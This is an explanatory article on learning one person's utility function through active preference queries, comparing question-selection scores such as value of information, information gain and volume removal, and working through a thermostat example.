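# Learning one person's utility function from a few well-chosen questions, and deciding when to stop asking

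## What does it mean to learn one person's utility function by asking questions?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them. It applies when the best choice depends on who is choosing, as it does for a patient weighing a risky test, an office worker who is always cold, or an artist looking for the right sheen on a rendered surface. In active elicitation, the questions come one at a time, and each depends on the answers so far. An optician does roughly this when flipping between two lenses and asking which looks sharper. Every question takes some of the person's time and patience, so the designer of the procedure must also decide when to stop asking.

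### A number for every option

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) define one over office temperatures in *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*. If a worker prefers 25°C to 20°C, then $u(25) > u(20)$, and the thermostat should aim for the temperature where $u$ is highest.

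These numbers summarise a person's preferences, and the person doesn't need to have them in mind. For any finite set of options, such numbers exist as long as the preferences meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. The first is completeness, which means the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good. The second is transitivity, which means that if they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they like C at least as much as A. No numbers can represent the preferences of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, because the number for tea would have to be greater than itself. Real people sometimes have circular preferences like these, so a practical method has to tolerate them.

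A utility function of this first sort is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters. That is not enough for choices that involve chance. Suppose one coin flip is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. But we could renumber the top option from 5 to 10 without changing the order, so the numbers would still represent the same preferences. The second flip would then average 5 and look better than the first.

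John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), following an idea of Frank Ramsey's, used lotteries to give the gaps between utility numbers a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with someone choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The questioner offers them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until they like both offers equally. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale, or 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

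Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any three options, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries never reverses which is better. A person who meets all four conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

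We can still choose the zero and the unit of the scale freely, so Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would do equally well. A ranking is enough to find someone's best option, but we need the gaps between utilities to judge how much they lose by getting their second-best option. A stopping rule that weighs this loss against the bother of another question also requires the gaps, plus a unit that the theorem does not supply.

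### Three ways to ask

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, advise asking people to compare options rather than rate them on a scale, say from one to ten, because people's use of a rating scale drifts over time, whereas they are good at comparing things. Each query, meaning one question about the person's preferences, is therefore a choice between two options. The user sees two images of a sphere, rendered in different materials, and clicks on the better one. The answer shows which of the two has the higher utility, but doesn't directly show how much higher.

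A standard gamble measures the gap in the same way as the holiday lottery. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, give a medical example. A patient is asked to imagine having a health condition that limits their activities, and whether they would take a single pill that cures it with probability $p$ and otherwise kills them painlessly. If death has utility 0 and being cured has utility 1, a patient who would take the pill values life with the condition at less than $p$, and a patient who would refuse values it at more. In the traditional interview, the questioner keeps changing $p$ until the patient's answer changes, then repeats the process for another condition. Chajewska and colleagues ask about a single value of $p$, and often ask about a different outcome next if that answer would help the decision more.

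Neither format suits a thermostat. In the offices that Awalgaonkar and colleagues used, a temperature change took about half an hour to settle, and they concluded from pilot studies that by then the occupant had very likely forgotten how the previous temperature felt. They asked a directional question instead: would you prefer it warmer or cooler, or are you satisfied? The occupant can answer without remembering an earlier temperature or thinking about probabilities. They read "warmer" as evidence that the utility function is rising at the current temperature, "cooler" as evidence that it is falling, and "satisfied" as evidence that it is flat.

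### From an answer to a probability

People misjudge, misclick and waver, so an answer is evidence about a utility function and not proof. A response model makes that precise by stating the probability of each answer, given the person's utility function. In the probit model, which psychologists know as the Thurstone–Mosteller law of comparative judgement, the person perceives the utility of each option plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of choosing A over B is then

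$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The logit model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, uses a different S-shaped curve:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))/s}},$$

with $s$ setting the amount of noise. Both give 50% when the options are equally good and approach certainty as the gap grows. In the probit model a gap of $1.19\sigma$ produces the right answer 80% of the time, and in the logit model a gap of $1.39s$ does. Double the gap and the figures are 95% and 94%, so little hangs on which curve one picks. For the directional question, Awalgaonkar and colleagues put the slope of the utility function where the gap stands in the probit formula. Near the peak, where the slope is almost zero, "warmer" and "cooler" become equally likely.

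Chajewska and colleagues don't include a noise term, so a patient who refuses the pill at $p = 0.6$ rules out every utility function that puts life with the condition below 0.6. They acknowledge that people answer unreliably near their point of indifference, but note that most of their questions to patients are well away from it. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.41 for the first question but only 0.13 by the third, so this reassurance is weaker for later questions.

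The prior assigns a probability to each possible utility function before the first question, and Bayes' rule updates those probabilities after each answer to give the posterior. Suppose a worker's utility function is equally likely to peak at 21°C, 23°C or 25°C, and the worker correctly says whether warmer or cooler would be better 80% of the time. At 22°C, the worker says warmer would be better. This answer has probability 0.2 if the peak is at 21°C, since it would be a mistake, and 0.8 if the peak is at 23°C or 25°C. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching figure and dividing by the sum of the products, 0.6, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. Next, at 24°C, the worker says cooler would be better.

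| Peak at | Before any query | After "warmer" at 22°C | After "cooler" at 24°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21°C | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 23°C | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 25°C | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

With a worker who never erred, these two answers would have settled the matter. With this one, 23°C is only the favourite. If the scheme now goes back to 22°C and the worker says "cooler", the probability of 23°C drops to 0.44, level with 21°C. One contradictory answer undoes a good deal of work. (The flat 80% is a simplification. Under the slope model the worker would err more often just beside the peak than on a steep stretch.)

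Three candidates are too few in practice, because a real utility function over temperature could peak anywhere and fall away at any rate. The usual prior is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. *Action*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook on machine learning from human preferences, gives the underlying assumption that similar items have similar utilities. The utilities at any handful of temperatures follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how closely any two of them move together. A common kernel makes the correlation between the utilities at $x$ and $x'$ equal to $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is the lengthscale. A short lengthscale gives wiggly curves and a long one gives gentle curves. With a lengthscale of 2°C, the correlation is 0.88 between 22°C and 23°C, and 0.01 between 22°C and 28°C, so an answer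 at 22°C shifts the estimate for 23°C a lot but hardly changes the estimate for 28°C.

With yes-or-no answers, the posterior over curves has no simple formula, so the software has to approximate it. Brochu and colleagues fit a normal distribution around the most probable curve, while Awalgaonkar and colleagues draw 3,000 samples. The prior matters more here than in most statistics because data are so scarce. Brochu and colleagues first estimated the kernel's settings from the answers, but decided that this was unsound with so few answers and used rules of thumb instead. Chajewska and colleagues had better evidence for their prior, a set of 51 utility functions that an earlier study had recorded from pregnant women considering prenatal tests, so a new patient's prior is the distribution of utility functions among women like her.

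### The loop, and why it has to be short

Put together, the pieces make a loop:

1. Put a query to the person and record the answer.
2. Update the posterior.
3. Test the stopping rule. If it holds, stop and recommend the estimated optimum, the option that the posterior now favours.
4. If not, score the possible next queries, pick the one with the highest score, and return to step 1.

Published schemes differ most at the third step. Chajewska and colleagues stop when the patient's expected loss of utility from stopping falls below a preset threshold. Awalgaonkar and colleagues check, among other things, whether the plausible range for the best temperature is narrow enough. The loop that Brochu and colleagues describe has no third step and simply repeats.

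The questioning cannot go on for long. Chajewska and colleagues doubt that many people would use a decision aid that starts with an interview of several hours, and tired people give worse answers. In the office study, each query required a half-hour wait, so ten queries took five hours. Wang and Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, add that utility functions are often too large and complex to elicit in full, even from a patient person. The prenatal testing problem has 108 possible outcomes, each combining factors such as the type of test, the health of the fetus and the chance of a later pregnancy. At five gambles per outcome, a complete interview would take 540 questions.

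A good recommendation does not require the complete utility function. When Chajewska and colleagues tested their scheme on the recorded utility functions, it stopped after an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and after 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter threshold. The longest run took 16 questions. These were replays of stored data, and live interviews might well take longer because people get tired or confused. The scheme needed few questions because most of the 108 numbers could change a good deal without altering which test is best for a given woman, so asking about them is unnecessary. Much of the decision depended on her attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome.

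The same holds for temperature. There are 17 settings half a degree apart between 20°C and 28°C. If the utility function has a single peak and the worker never errs, each answer of "warmer" or "cooler" can rule out about half of the remaining settings, so at most five answers will find the best one. They would leave almost everything else about the curve unknown, including how unpleasant 27°C is, but that doesn't matter for setting the thermostat. Learning a worker's whole satisfaction profile can take many more answers. Awalgaonkar and colleagues cite an earlier study that needed more than 90 votes before the profile settled.

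Brochu and colleagues compared two versions of their program. One chose queries likely to turn up something better than the best option so far, and the other chose queries where its estimate of the utility function was most uncertain, as one would to map the whole function. On an artificial utility function with two adjustable parameters, the first version did better after 20 queries than the second did after 50. With six parameters, neither came close to the optimum in 50 queries. They then asked five people to find a particular material among 38 by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. Each method was tested in 50 trials, and neither the subjects nor the experimenter knew which one was running. The search for improvement took 8.6 clicks on average, compared with 17.9 for the mapping approach and 18.4 for images picked more or less at random. The subjects knew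 when to stop because the target was on the screen in front of them, whereas a patient or a chilly office worker has no such target to compare against.

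## How does a scheme choose the next question?

Brochu and colleagues' comparison showed that choosing queries well can halve the person's work. A scheme ranks possible queries by a score called its acquisition function. What this score should measure is not obvious, because an answer can reveal a lot about a person and still be useless for the decision at hand. One popular score is highest for a question whose answer reveals nothing.

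### What one more answer is worth

The value of information is the amount by which one more answer improves the final recommendation, on average. If questioning stopped now, the scheme would recommend the option with the highest expected utility under the posterior. Call that expected utility $U^*$. After hearing answer $a$, it would recommend whatever is best under the new posterior, with expected utility $U^*_a$. The value of asking query $q$ is then

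$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a)\,U^*_a - U^*,$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of hearing answer $a$, as the scheme predicts it before asking.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells four laptops. Half of its customers are video editors, who care only about processor speed, and half are travelling executives, who care only about battery life.

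| Laptop | Utility to an editor | Utility to a traveller | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Fairly fast | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fairly long-lasting | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Longest-lasting | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

If the shop asks nothing, its best option is to recommend one of the two compromise models, for an expected utility of 0.55. An answer that reveals the customer's type raises this to 1, because the shop can then recommend the right extreme model. The question is therefore worth 0.45. The customer's expected loss before the question is also 0.45, since everyone has some laptop worth 1 to them and would get one worth 0.55 on average. The value of information always equals the average fall in expected loss, so it is the natural score for a scheme that stops once the expected loss is small.

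A question has value only if an answer to it could change the recommendation. If the shop would recommend the same laptop whatever the customer said, the question has no value.

### Counting bits

Many schemes try to reduce uncertainty about the utility function instead, and leave the decision out of the score. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the possibilities. Its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 gamble has 0.72 and a certainty has 0. The information gain of a query is the expected drop in the entropy of the utility function $u$:

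$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(u) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(u \mid a).$$

The answer carries as much information about the utility function as the utility function carries about the answer, so we can turn the formula round:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_u\big[H(a \mid u)\big].$$

Here $H(a)$ is the scheme's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the person's utility function, averaged over the posterior. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) interprets this term as the person's own uncertainty when answering. A good question has an answer that the scheme can't predict but the person can give without hesitation.

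Suppose the person is equally likely to be an editor or a traveller, and a question has two possible answers. If both types are equally likely to give either answer, the scheme and the person each have 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, so the gain is 0 bits. If editors always give one answer and travellers always give the other, the person's uncertainty is zero and the gain is the full 1 bit. If each type gives its own answer 80% of the time, the person's uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the gain is about 0.28. The original formula gives the same result, because the answer moves the scheme's probabilities for the two types from 50–50 to 80–20, which reduces its uncertainty about the type from 1 bit to 0.72.

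The question that yields the most bits of information may not improve the recommendation. Suppose we know that a customer values a lightweight laptop at 1 and two heavy gaming laptops at 0.2 and 0.4. We don't know which gaming laptop they prefer, and both are equally likely. Asking them yields one bit if they answer without error, but we would recommend the lightweight laptop either way, so the value of information is zero. Now add a new model that has a 10% chance of being worth 1.5 to the customer and is otherwise worth 0. Asking them to compare it with the lightweight laptop yields only 0.47 bits. But one time in ten, the answer leads us to recommend the new model, which raises their utility from 1 to 1.5, so the value of information is 0.05. A scheme that maximizes bits would still ask about the gaming laptops first.

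This objection to information gain is serious when there is only one choice to make, but weaker when the utility function has to guide many later decisions that the designer can't list in advance. A household robot that learns how its owner feels about speed, breakages and obstacles will use that knowledge in situations nobody asked about, so information that doesn't affect today's decision may affect a later one.

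### How a pointless question can get the top score

Volume removal is a cruder way to reduce uncertainty. The idea is to discard as many candidate utility functions as possible with each answer. Before Bayes' rule rescales the candidates' probabilities to sum to 1, the total left after answer $a$ is $P(a)$, so the answer has removed $1 - P(a)$. Averaged over the possible answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{VR}(q) = \sum_a P(a)\big(1-P(a)\big) = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2.$$

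This formula uses only the scheme's predictions. Like $H(a)$, it is highest when all answers seem equally likely, but it has no term for the person's uncertainty. The scores for the editor and the traveller are as follows.

| How often each type gives its own answer | Value of information | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
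| 100% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 |

Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal can score a worthless question as highly as a perfect one. With $K$ options, the score can never exceed $1 - 1/K$. If all $K$ options are identical, the response model makes every choice equally likely whatever the person's utility function, and the score reaches that maximum. So the question "do you prefer A or A?" is optimal by this measure, although the answer contains no information. Under information gain, the same question scores zero, the lowest score possible.

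Volume removal had nonetheless worked well in earlier robotics research. Bıyık and colleagues' explanation is that the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck on a local peak, and the question found there tends to be more informative than the one that actually scores highest.

Volume removal can also choose questions that are nearly pointless. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast its owner would like it to move when it reaches for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the owner's favourite. Volume removal may lead the robot to ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half but which nobody could answer reliably. Asking about 2 or 8 splits the range at the same point. Suppose that utility falls by one unit for each metre per second away from the favourite, and that the owner answers according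 to the logit model with $s = 1$. Then the question about 4.9 and 5.1 yields about 0.007 bits of information and the one about 2 and 8 yields about 0.76, but volume removal scores both at 0.5.

The flaw comes entirely from noise in the answers. If people never erred, the person's uncertainty would always be zero, and the two scores would rank two-option questions in the same order. Information gain does better because it uses the response model to judge which questions are hard, so its advantage depends on how accurate that model is. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learning a separate response model for each user.

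### Easy questions, tested on simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two scores on four simulated tasks. One was an abstract control problem, and the others were driving a car near another vehicle, tossing an object into baskets and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. Each query was a choice of the better of two possible movements. For each task, they drew 100 random utility functions, each a weighted sum of features such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and let the scheme choose from 500,000 queries. They measured progress by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones.

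Information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes with it. They gave 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers on average, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. Letting them say "about equal" cut these figures to between 1.1 and 1.7 for information gain and between 2.0 and 2.8 for volume removal. Questions picked at random caused only slightly more mistakes than information gain did, so the difference may be more because volume removal's questions are unusually hard than because information gain's are unusually easy.

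These simulations suit information gain because the simulated users made errors according to the kind of formula that the scheme used to predict them, and real people might not. Bıyık and colleagues therefore recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Each participant ranked the relevant features, to encourage consistent answers, and then answered 30 questions. Each method chose 15 of the questions, which were asked in random order so that participants couldn't tell which method a question came from. After each question, participants rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

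People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings ($p < 0.005$). Volume removal also produced more pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for driving ($p < 0.05$) and tossing ($p < 0.005$) but not for the Fetch robot. At the end of the driving and tossing sessions, participants compared two movements, each optimised for the utility function that one of the methods had learned. They preferred the information-gain movement in both settings ($p < 0.05$).

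That last comparison matters most, because an easy interview is no use if it ends in a poor recommendation. The samples were small, and nobody can check a real person's learned utility function against the true one. Still, the results from people agreed with the simulations, and the reason for the result is clear from the formula. The study compared information gain only with volume removal, so we don't know from it whether information gain is better than a score that takes the decision into account.

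### The best shortlist is also the best question

When the aim is one good recommendation, the main obstacle to always choosing questions by their value of information is computing time. A shop with 506 products has 127,765 possible pairs to ask about. For each pair, the scheme has to work out the posterior after each possible answer and then find the best of all 506 products under each posterior. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that finding the best query this way took two weeks on a data set of that size.

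They found a way round this by looking at a different problem. Suppose a shop shows a customer a shortlist of $k$ products and the customer takes the one they like best. The best shortlist $S$ is the one with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x \in S} u(x)\Big],$$

the expected utility of the best product on it. This is easier to compute, because it needs no new posterior for each answer. It also seems to be a different goal from asking a good question. A shortlist should contain things that the customer will like, whereas a question should reveal something new. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, if people answer without error, the best shortlist of $k$ options is also the $k$-option query with the highest value of information.

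When the laptop shop asks "fairly fast or fairly long-lasting?", an editor picks the fairly fast model, and the shop then recommends the fastest one. A traveller picks the fairly long-lasting model, and the shop recommends the longest-lasting one. If the shop instead put those two recommendations on a shortlist, customers choosing for themselves would do at least as well as when the shop chose for them. The same reasoning applies to any query, so for every query there is a shortlist worth at least as much. Conversely, any shortlist is worth at least as much when used as a query, because after hearing the customer's choice the shop can recommend the chosen product or something better. The best shortlist must therefore also be a best query.

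The products that look best individually don't always make the best shortlist. In the laptop shop, the two compromise models look best individually, but a customer choosing between them gets a utility of 0.6. Any customer choosing between the two extreme models gets a utility of 1, although each of those models looks worse on its own.

The theorem comes with conditions. It covers queries that ask people to pick from a set of options, and it judges each query as if it were the last. Its strength also depends on the kind of errors people make:

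- If people never err, the result is exact.
- If they pick each wrong option with the same small probability, however bad it is, the result is still exact, provided that the comparison includes sets of fewer than $k$ options.
- If they follow the logit model, the best shortlist is only nearly the best query. For pairs, the shortfall is at most $0.28s$, where $s$ is the noise setting in the logit formula. When two options differ by that little, people pick the better one only 57% of the time.

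The shortcut makes a large practical difference. On the data set of 506 products, building the shortlist one product at a time, always adding the one that helps most, took 0.93 seconds. A second method, which took 0.05 seconds, starts with any set, replaces each product with the one the shop would recommend if the customer chose it, and repeats until nothing changes. In the laptop shop, this turns any pair into the two extreme models in one step. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best set. In the laptop shop, adding one product at a time gives a compromise model and an extreme one, a set worth 0.8, while the best set is worth 1.

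Viappiani and Boutilier tested these methods on simulated customers choosing among 187 rental flats. When each question compared two flats and customers answered without error, the one-at-a-time method found the customer's best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions. With three flats per question and logit errors in the answers, it took about 5 questions with little noise and about 12 with more. On Boston house data with the higher noise level, it got stuck on the wrong house in a few runs.

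The result also lets the customer decide when to stop. If the products on the screen are always the best ones to choose from, the customer can take one and leave, and the shop doesn't need a separate recommendation phase.

### qEUBO

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, applied the idea to problems where the options form a continuous range, such as the settings of an animation. The name stands for the expected utility of the best option, with $q$ for the number of options in a query. The method asks about the set whose best member has the highest expected utility, which is the same formula as for shortlists. It scores each set as if the person will always pick the best member. Viappiani and Boutilier's definition allows for mistaken choices, so the two methods can choose different queries when answers are noisy. The difference may not matter much, since Viappiani and Boutilier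 saw no advantage in allowing for logit noise when they optimised their own shortlists.

For two options under a Gaussian process, the score has a simple formula. If both have expected utility $m$, it is

$$m + 0.40\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. A query scores well if both options are promising and it is unclear which is better. Two strong options with $m = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.1$ score 0.64, while two weak ones with $m = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.5$ score 0.50. Information gain would choose the weak pair, because the answer would reveal more.

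Astudillo and colleagues tested qEUBO on six problems with four to seven adjustable parameters. Three were standard mathematical test functions, and the others were based on data about sushi preferences, car cab design and an animation of fire. A program answered the queries with moderate logit noise. With two options per query, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except the car cab. One rival method, which maximises information about which option is best rather than about the whole utility function, took 13 to 25 seconds to choose each query, compared with 7 to 12 for qEUBO. Another, based on expected improvement (the average amount by which a candidate beats the best so far), did well at first but later tended to stall.

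qEUBO reached the same regret in fewer queries when each query offered four options instead of two. The answers were simulated, so this result doesn't show whether a real person would save time, since comparing four animations may take longer than comparing two.

The length of these tests is a bigger worry. Every run began with four random queries per parameter, or 16 to 28 questions before qEUBO chose any. That is at least as many as in Chajewska and colleagues' longest simulated interview, and each run then continued for another 150 questions. The tests are good evidence about which score performs best in a long search, but they show less about the first ten questions, which may be all that a patient or an office worker will answer.

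### Why most schemes look only one question ahead

All of these scores measure a question's value as if no other question would follow. An ideal scheme would plan the whole interview, choosing each question partly for the follow-up questions it makes possible. This can be formulated as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem with a hidden state, which here is the utility function. Viappiani and Boutilier call this approach impractical for all but trivial problems. The shop with 506 products has 127,765 possible pairs to ask about, and each pair has two possible answers, so choosing one question means considering about 255,000 cases. Looking two questions ahead means considering about 65 billion.

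For information gain, planning further ahead has limited benefit. Bıyık and colleagues show that always choosing the most informative next question yields at least 63% of the bits that the best sequence of the same length would yield. Asking three times as many questions as that best sequence raises the guarantee to 95% of its bits. Returns diminish because each question is most informative when it is asked first, so choosing one question at a time never misses a question that only becomes informative later.

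*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) describes a case in which looking ahead adds nothing. It assumes that people err at a fixed rate, however close the options are. This limits how much each answer can reveal. If people are right 80% of the time, the limit for a two-option question is 0.28 bits. If the designer can invent options freely, some question always reaches that limit, whatever the earlier answers were, so no plan can beat asking such a question every time. Ten of these questions would yield 2.8 bits. But the assumption also makes every question equally hard, so asking about 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is as good as asking about 2 or 8. If close choices are in fact harder, the exact guarantee no longer holds.

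The value of information has no such guarantee, because two answers can be worth something together when neither is worth anything alone. Suppose a city break is worth 0.6 to someone for certain, and a beach holiday is worth 1 if they like both heat and the sea, and 0 otherwise. They have a 50% chance of liking each, independently of the other, so the beach holiday has an expected utility of 0.25. Learning that they like heat would raise that only to 0.5, so we would recommend the city break whatever they answered, and the question is worth zero. The same is true of the question about the sea. Asking both is worth 0.1, because a quarter of the time both answers are yes and the person gains 0.4 by switching to the beach holiday. A scheme that looks one step ahead would therefore ask neither question if it scored them by the value of information, but both if it scored them by bits, since each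 answer yields one bit.

Asking the person to choose between the two holidays avoids the problem if they never err. They pick the beach a quarter of the time, so this single question is worth the whole 0.1. With error-free answers, comparing the current favourite with any option that might beat it always has some value. But if answers are right only 80% of the time, the problem returns. When the person picks the beach, its expected utility rises only to 0.57, and we would still recommend the city break. If they picked it again, and the errors were independent, its expected utility would reach 0.84 and the recommendation would change. Two answers are worth about 0.05 on average, but the first has a one-step score of zero.

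## How does such a scheme find one office worker's preferred temperature?

A thermostat has a single dial, so we can follow one scheme through all its steps. Office heating standards are set to suit people on average, but Awalgaonkar and colleagues cite field data suggesting that individuals' preferred temperatures can differ by as much as 3°C. Their scheme looks for one person's favourite among 17 settings from 20°C to 28°C, spaced half a degree apart because that is roughly the smallest difference people notice.

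### What an answer of "warmer" rules out

Because of the half-hour wait between temperatures, the occupant says whether they want the room warmer, cooler or unchanged, instead of comparing two temperatures. The scheme records "warmer" as 1, "cooler" as −1 and "satisfied" as 0, and treats the number as the sign of the utility function's slope at the current temperature.

Asking an occupant whether they want the room warmer or cooler can reveal more than asking which of two temperatures they prefer. Suppose their utility function rises to a single peak and then falls as temperature increases. If they prefer 23°C to 21°C, the peak could be anywhere above 21°C. If they say "warmer" at 23°C, the peak must be above 23°C, and the scheme has to try only one temperature to learn this.

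The scheme also never moves the temperature by more than 3°C at a time, to spare the occupant drastic changes. If it starts at 21°C, it can't go straight to 25°C, however promising 25°C looks.

### Building in a single peak

The inference from "warmer" at 23°C depends on the curve having only one peak, which an ordinary Gaussian process doesn't guarantee. Suppose we use the common kernel with a lengthscale of 2°C and know that a worker's utility is rising at 24°C. The prior then gives a 50% chance that it is rising at 22°C and a 63% chance that it is falling at 21°C. This is implausible, because a real person who wants more heat at 24°C would want more at 21°C too. It happens because curves drawn from this prior wiggle, so a rise in one place tends to go with a fall about one and a half lengthscales away.

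Awalgaonkar and colleagues get rid of the wiggles with a helper curve, $g$, which has a Gaussian process prior of its own. The construction has two steps:

1. The software treats it as an observed fact that $g$ is falling at each of the 17 settings. Nobody has observed any such thing, so these are called virtual observations. A curve that only falls can cross zero at most once.
2. The software ties the slope of the utility function to the sign of $g$ at the same 17 settings. Where $g$ is positive, utility rises with temperature, and where $g$ is negative, it falls. Since $g$ can change sign only once, from positive to negative, utility can have only one peak.

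The constraint in the second step is looser than the paper's term "strict" suggests. The formula gives agreement between the two signs a weight of $\Phi(g)$, which is 98% where $g$ is 2 but only 69% where $g$ is 0.5. An extra wiggle close to the peak is therefore unlikely but possible. This doesn't seem to have mattered in practice, since all the sampled curves reported for the simulated occupants had one peak.

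With this prior, if the occupant answers "warmer" at 21°C, the model can predict with confidence that they would also say "warmer" at 20°C and 20.5°C, so there is no need to ask. If they then answer "cooler" at 26°C, their preferred temperature is very probably between 21°C and 26°C. Without the constraint, this kind of search asks too many questions at the ends of the range, where uncertainty is high because there are fewer neighbouring answers. The constraint reduces that uncertainty by using answers from further inside the range to predict those at the ends.

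But a mistaken answer now affects as many settings as a correct one does. If a worker whose favourite is 25°C has just run up the stairs and says "cooler" at 23.5°C, the model assigns less probability to every setting above 23.5°C, including 25°C. Later answers can correct this, but each takes half an hour.

The assumption can also be false. Some people are equally happy over a range of several degrees, so they have no single favourite temperature. Two of the six people in the later office trial seemed to be like this. For such people, Awalgaonkar and colleagues suggest loosening the tie between the two curves or going back to an ordinary Gaussian process, but nobody knows in advance who these people are.

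### Which temperature to try next

The scheme chooses each new temperature by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best temperature tried so far, counting shortfalls as zero. Let $m$ be the predicted utility at the candidate temperature, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that prediction, and $b$ the highest predicted utility among the temperatures already tried. The standard formula is

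$$\mathrm{EI} = \sigma\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \varphi(\gamma)\big], \qquad \gamma = \frac{m-b}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal bell curve.

Suppose the best temperature so far has a predicted utility of 0.80, and a candidate has $m = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.10$. Then $\gamma = -0.5$, $\Phi(\gamma) = 0.309$ and $\varphi(\gamma) = 0.352$. The expected improvement is $0.10 \times (-0.5 \times 0.309 + 0.352)$, or about 0.020. The candidate is probably slightly worse than the best temperature so far, but it has some chance of being better, and the expected improvement combines that chance with the size of the possible gain.

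| Candidate | $m$ | $\sigma$ | Expected improvement | Same formula with $\gamma$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse, fairly certain | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| Worse, very uncertain | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.079 | 0.279 |
| Much worse, fairly certain | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00004 | 0.300 |

The scheme would try the second candidate. Its predicted utility is lower than the first one's, but the prediction is so uncertain that the true utility could easily be much higher than 0.80.

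The last column uses $\gamma$ as the paper prints it, $(b-m)/\sigma$, which has the sign reversed. Brochu and colleagues print the same formula. It is correct for finding the lowest point of a curve, but for finding the highest it gives the average shortfall, and a thermostat programmed with it would favor uncomfortable temperatures. In the table, it picks the candidate that is almost certainly much worse.

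The error seems to be only in the paper's text. In one simulated run, the occupant said "warmer" at 23.5°C and "cooler" at 26°C. The reversed score would have favoured settings outside that range, where utility must be lower, but the scheme went to 24.5°C.

The scheme works out the score for each curve it has sampled from the posterior and averages the results, rather than applying the formula to a single best-guess curve. The average therefore also accounts for uncertainty about the curve's lengthscale and height.

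Expected improvement was a slightly odd choice for this problem because it comes from experiments in which trying an option shows how good it is. Here the occupant only says whether they want it warmer or cooler. Expected improvement can therefore be high for a temperature where the answer is almost certain in advance, and where the value of information, as defined in the last section, is close to zero.

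### Three simulated occupants

Awalgaonkar and colleagues first tried the scheme on three simulated occupants, whose utility functions peaked at 25°C, 23.34°C and 22.1°C. Each run began at 21°C and lasted ten queries. The first six queries for the first occupant went as follows.

| Query | Temperature | Answer | Where the peak must be, if all answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21°C | Warmer | 21–28°C |
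| 2 | 23.5°C | Warmer | 23.5–28°C |
| 3 | 26°C | Cooler | 23.5–26°C |
| 4 | 24.5°C | Warmer | 24.5–26°C |
| 5 | 25.5°C | Cooler | 24.5–25.5°C |
| 6 | 25°C | Satisfied | 25°C |

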